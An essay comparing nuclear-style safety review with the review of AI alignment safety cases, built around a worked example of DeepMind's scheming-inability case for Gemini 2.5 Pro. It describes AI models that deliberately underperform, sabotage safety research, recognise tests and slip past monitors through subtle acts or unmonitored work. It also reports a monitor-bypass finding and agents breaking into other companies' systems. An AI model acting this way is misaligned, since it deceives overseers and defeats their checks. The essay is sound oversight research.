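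The claim matters because even a model used only for a company's internal research could do great harm. It might omit a few worrying results from an experiment so that a dangerous successor looked safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) calls this a precursor pathway, in which one model weakens a company's defences and a later one exploits the weakness. The paper reviews Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims.

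The developer's case rests on three smaller claims:

- The model had a chance to sabotage 3,000 test tasks and sabotaged none of them.
- It would behave the same way in real research.
- If it did tamper with something, an automated monitor or the research staff would probably notice before anyone relied on the result.

### Delegated review

The developer first grades the alignment claim by the harm that would follow if it were false. As with a modification to a British nuclear plant, the developer assumes that nothing limits the damage. Here that means the model sabotages research and neither the monitor nor the staff notice, so a good monitor doesn't justify a lower category. If the model only formats charts, the developer might lose a few weeks of work. If it tests the safety of its successor, the developer might release a dangerous model, so the claim belongs in the highest category.

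The grade applies to a particular use of the model. If the developer later lets the model start training runs without asking anyone, that is a modification and needs its own grade, even though the model is the same.

The head of the assessors then chooses reviewers from outside the team that wrote the case. Under ONR's definition of independence, these reviewers should not manage the research, have a stake in the answer or have helped to develop the argument. The second condition is hard to meet at an AI company, where staff often own shares that could gain value from a quick release. The company could at least avoid tying assessors' bonuses to release dates.

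Before opening the case, each assessor writes down ways in which the claim could be false. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work alone first and then compare notes, to avoid groupthink. The combined list might include:

- The model recognises tests and behaves well in them.
- It sabotages only one kind of research, such as work on detecting sabotage.
- It deliberately does mediocre work, so no single action looks wrong.
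- The monitor is a closely related model that overlooks the same things.
- Some of the model's work never reaches the monitor.
- Staff come to trust the model and stop checking its results.

The assessors look for each item in the case, find nothing about whether the model might deliberately do mediocre work, and raise this in writing. The authors could run new experiments to see whether the model does better when it has a strong reason to, or narrow the claim to tasks whose results a person can easily check. If managers want to go ahead without either, they must record why. ONR also looks for boards whose outside directors can commission independent advice, which would help if the directors did not understand the dispute.

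The claim then goes to a committee with outside members. British rules would allow the committee to meet with only one outside member present, but an AI company probably needs more, since its insiders are likely to share many assumptions. The committee might ask whether the research team has enough people to check the model's work by hand, or whether the schedule leaves time to act on a bad result. If the company intended to reject the committee's advice, it would have to tell the regulator and give reasons.

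The regulator inspects the arrangement and leaves the review of most individual claims to the company. Inspectors might read a year of assessors' reports, look for claims placed in too low a category, and ask managers when they last delayed something because of an assessor's concern.

The developer could also test the assessors in a way that is impossible with a reactor. It could train a small model to sabotage research, write its usual safety case for that model and give the case to the assessors without warning them. If they approved it, the regulator would know that their methods miss at least one kind of sabotage. A rejection would be weaker evidence that their methods work, because a model trained to sabotage may be easier to catch than one that developed the tendency without such training.

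### Regulator-led review

Under regulator-led review, the developer's own assessors approve the case before the developer submits it to a public authority. Inspectors write their own list of what the case should cover, then trace one narrow claim down to the original evidence, a check Dallas calls a "deep thin slice".

The inspectors choose the claim about the monitor. The main report gives a detection rate of 95%. According to the supporting document, staff planted 200 acts of sabotage in research transcripts and the monitor caught 190. The inspectors ask for all 200 transcripts and read them. In 160, the sabotage is crude, such as deleting a data file, and the monitor caught every case. In the other 40, it is subtle, such as leaving a few results out of an average, and the monitor caught 30. A model trying to avoid detection would presumably be subtle, so the relevant detection rate is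 75%.

Next they check how much of the model's work the monitor covers. If it covers 80%, the chance of catching a subtle act is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The chance is lower if the model can detect which work is unmonitored.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Changing a single setting made the company's software misclassify an AI agent's activity, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An inspector who read only the submitted documents would probably have missed it.

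The regulator's decision is a hold point, meaning the developer may not use the model for safety research until the regulator agrees. With detection at 60%, the regulator might refuse, or allow the model to write code only if a person reviews it. ONR limited its permission at Hunterston B by capping the reactor's total output. An AI regulator could similarly allow a fixed amount of research, after which the developer would have to report what the monitor had found and ask for permission again.

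The hold point has to come before internal use, and American nuclear law offers a precedent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a company needs the NRC's permission before building and operating even a test reactor. But a model is easier to hide than a reactor. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for government approval of advanced models, warns that a company could secretly use a model internally, or deploy a different model from the one the regulator approved. Inspectors would need some way to check which model was running, perhaps by comparing a digital fingerprint of its files with that of the approved version.

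Before the regulator decides, a standing panel of outside experts reads the whole case and publishes its advice. It might notice that two of the developer's claims depend on the same evidence. Staff concluded from the model's written reasoning that the model did not recognise the tests, and the monitor reads the same reasoning to detect sabotage. If that reasoning is misleading, both claims could fail. Inspectors who each reviewed one topic might have missed this and accepted their own parts of the case. Like the ACRS, the panel could hear confidential details in private and still publish its letter.

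### Comparing the two

| | Delegated review | Regulator-led review |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Assessors can use live systems and question the authors every day | Inspectors see what they ask for, if the law entitles them to it |
| Expertise | Close knowledge of one company's models | Knowledge of several companies, but specialists are hard to recruit |
| Incentives | Pay, shares and friendships may all favour release | No financial stake, but exposed to political pressure and capture |
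| Power to stop | Whatever the company's rules allow | Set by law |
| Publication | Normally none | Findings and expert advice, minus confidential details |
| Delay | Small if assessors start during training | Probably months for a thorough first review |

The difference in access could shrink if developers gave outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, as Charnock and colleagues want. But evaluators may lack the access they need even when they work on site. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A regulator with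 a legal right to the data would at least not have to negotiate for it.

More contact also makes capture more likely. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, looks at how bank and nuclear supervisors deal with this. Its remedies, taken from the researcher Peter Wills, include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and examining one subject at several companies at once. The second would suit the monitoring claim well, because an inspector who had seen how four companies test their monitors would quickly notice if one used only crude sabotage in its tests.

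A regulator can also lose its independence from the government. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* that this has happened to the NRC. An AI regulator could face similar pressure from a government that wanted its country's developers to stay ahead of foreign competitors. Publishing the evidence and the expert advice would make it easier to see when a decision went against them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the NRC's public licensing process critical to confidence in nuclear energy, and public review might similarly support confidence in AI.

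Delay may be the hardest problem for a regulator. Barrett's six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total, on one round of comments on one published case. More full-time staff would help, but a regulator that started each review from scratch could still fall behind new releases.

The regulator could instead review a developer's methods thoroughly once and then focus on what had changed, as the NRC did with the second Hermes reactor. This is riskier for AI than for reactors, because nobody can reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's aims. The regulator would therefore have to repeat at least some tests on every new model.

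### What a combination would need

In a combined system, the company's assessors could review every claim, while the regulator inspected their work and examined a sample of claims itself. Claims in the highest category would also need the regulator's agreement. Several conditions would have to hold for this system to work.

The regulator would need a legal right to see anything the assessors had seen, including raw transcripts. Its inspectors should write their own list of possible failures before reading the assessors' report. The assessors should also be free to talk to the regulator without their managers present. Dallas notes that a company's internal assurance team may know about areas of regulatory concern, but assessors are unlikely to volunteer what they know if they could lose their jobs for it.

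The regulator should also publish how many claims it examined and how often it found a serious fault that the assessors had missed, as ONR could for plant modifications. After a few years, the totals would help show which companies needed closer attention.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes some researchers' proposals to divide the work differently. Private auditors would check governance and security under public oversight, while a public body would take part directly in the model evaluations most critical to safety. The public body would then be working where independence matters most, but also where it would have the most trouble hiring staff.

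Charnock and colleagues propose a system that could start without new law. Outside evaluators would work inside the developer continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings it merely disliked. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the system matured, concerns left unresolved would go to a government body. The evaluators could not stop the developer, so a developer that ignored them would mainly risk its reputation until a government had the power to act.

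### What AI reviews already have

| Part of the nuclear arrangements | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|
| A written safety argument | Anthropic's risk reports; Google DeepMind's published case |
| Grading by unmitigated harm | Thresholds based on what a model can do, which is only partly similar |
| Assessors outside the authoring team | Anthropic has used them |
| A duty to answer concerns in writing | No general duty, though METR publishes its concerns |
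| A safety committee with outside members | OpenAI's board committee, whose members are all company directors |
| A regulator that inspects internal review | None |
| Outsiders who read raw transcripts | METR, at Anthropic and OpenAI, with limits |
| A hold point controlled by a public authority | None |
| A standing expert panel that publishes advice on each case | None |

AI companies have therefore started with the parts they can set up voluntarily. Most of the missing parts need a public authority. Illinois has gone a little further than other states. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to Charnock and colleagues.

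### Where the analogy is weak

An ONR inspector usually judges a case against relevant good practice. No such practice exists for the monitor in the example, so nobody can say whether catching 60% of subtle sabotage is good enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that other industries derive their safety requirements from established standards, which advanced AI lacks. Even a basic term can be left undefined. Google DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so Barrett and colleagues had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

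Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI safety cases for tending to argue that a finished model is safe because the developer looked for bad behaviour and found none. The argument from 3,000 clean tests is of this kind. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only part of the evidence. A better AI safety case would also explain which training choices made sabotage less likely. But nobody can yet calculate a model's aims from its training the way an engineer can calculate how hot fuel cladding will get.

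The British legal test is also difficult to apply. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They suggest that ALARP would help, but it is hard to see how a numerical comparison could work, because any cost is small next to an infinite harm. Inspectors could still ask what more the developer could reasonably do.

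AI developers also have few measured failure rates. If the 3,000 tests were a random sample of real work, finding no sabotage would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000, since 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. A model that did a million research tasks a month could still sabotage nearly 1,000 of them. Nuclear analysts estimate the chance of much rarer accidents by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but a model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), on the use of AI in nuclear plants, predicts that the certainty required there will be a challenge for traditional safety cases.

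The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that the model would sabotage research, and *r* the chance that such a model would pass every test anyway. If a harmless model always passes, then after a clean result the chance that the model would sabotage research is

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If *p* is 5% and *r* is 10%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If the model recognises tests well enough that *r* is 90%, the chance falls only to 4.5%, and running more tests of the same kind would not help much.

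Davis-Besse is a closer parallel than cracked graphite to a model that may hide its flaws, because staff there misled the NRC about a reactor lid that inspectors could have examined. For a model, the equivalent of examining the lid might be reading transcripts of its real work or studying its internal workings instead of its answers, though both methods are still imperfect. Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of behaviour alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on Google DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant ability in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

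Staffing would be difficult, even though the number of supervisors needed is modest. According to the essay on continuous supervision, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014, and three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI. At the same ratio, a regulator would need between 45 and 120 supervisors. But Charnock and colleagues say that few organisations are qualified to do this work. They suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A longer ban would protect secrets better but deter more recruits.

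### What nuclear history offers in reply

Nuclear regulators also began with designs they did not understand, and reviewers had to judge them before anyone could write down what good practice was. The ACRS gave some of its most valuable advice, such as asking for a stronger containment at Piqua, more than a decade before the first Standard Review Plan.

Outsiders can find flaws in AI safety arguments too. Google DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues replied by citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They could find this flaw from experience of how other systems fail, without secret information.

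An AI panel would lack the well-understood physics that the ACRS could rely on. March-Leuba could estimate the danger of NuScale's diluted water with a few lines of arithmetic, because the effect of boron on a chain reaction is known. An AI panel could find a gap in an alignment argument, but it would have no similar way to estimate how much the gap matters.

Nuclear regulators have also adapted slowly. Congress directed the NRC in 2019 to start work on licensing rules for any reactor technology, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). The agency finished them in March 2026. In those seven years, AI models went from struggling to write a coherent page to doing research.

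*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests a faster start, in which governments could require developers to submit safety cases without giving regulators any power to restrict a model. Regulators would then gain experience before deciding whether they needed such powers. But a developer could ignore the first serious objection, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1956. The essay on continuous supervision argues that because AI has no agreed measures of safety, supervisors should have discretion instead of fixed rules.

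### Researchers for and against the nuclear model

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance. Many concern weapons, arms races or international agencies, and work on domestic safety regulation is relatively new. Some of the best-known objections to the nuclear comparison therefore concern international control rather than domestic regulation. *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) and *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) both respond to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second paper argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the comparison inflates hopes of controlling its spread. That may be right, but a regulator could still review the few companies with the most advanced models. The objection would matter more if many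 companies could build equally dangerous models.

Other researchers want governments to require companies to get permission before developing or deploying some models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed licences for widely deploying the riskiest models. It said developing them might also need a licence, partly because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies notify the government of large training runs and, as risks rose, submit a risk assessment before each one. It compares these assessments to nuclear safety cases.

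*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying a different part of the nuclear system to AI. Developers would be liable, up to a limit, for certain catastrophes even if nobody could prove negligence, and they would have to carry insurance. An insurer would then have its own reason to check an alignment claim, but it would have as little data on failure rates as a regulator.

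The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf supports assessing AI with nuclear methods but opposes general licensing. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), she argues that licences would cover too much, because AI consists of ordinary hardware and software, and would favour a privileged few. She would apply nuclear-style scrutiny to the harms AI already causes, since small failures can combine into large ones. She regarded extinction from AI as hypothetical. Since then, AI agents have escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, so regulators now have real failures of control to study, though none was a catastrophe.

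Khlaaf's position shows that a government could adopt the deep thin slice without the licence. A government could also do the reverse, which would probably be worse, and give a regulator the power to stop a model but no good way to judge the claim. The worked example, including its grading by unmitigated harm and its limits on internal use, extends ONR's and the NRC's practice and does not come from these researchers. Feakins and colleagues would probably welcome the borrowing, since they complain that AI developers have taken the name "safety case" without enough of the engineering behind it. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where a nuclear policy would not transfer, because we learn something by finding out why.
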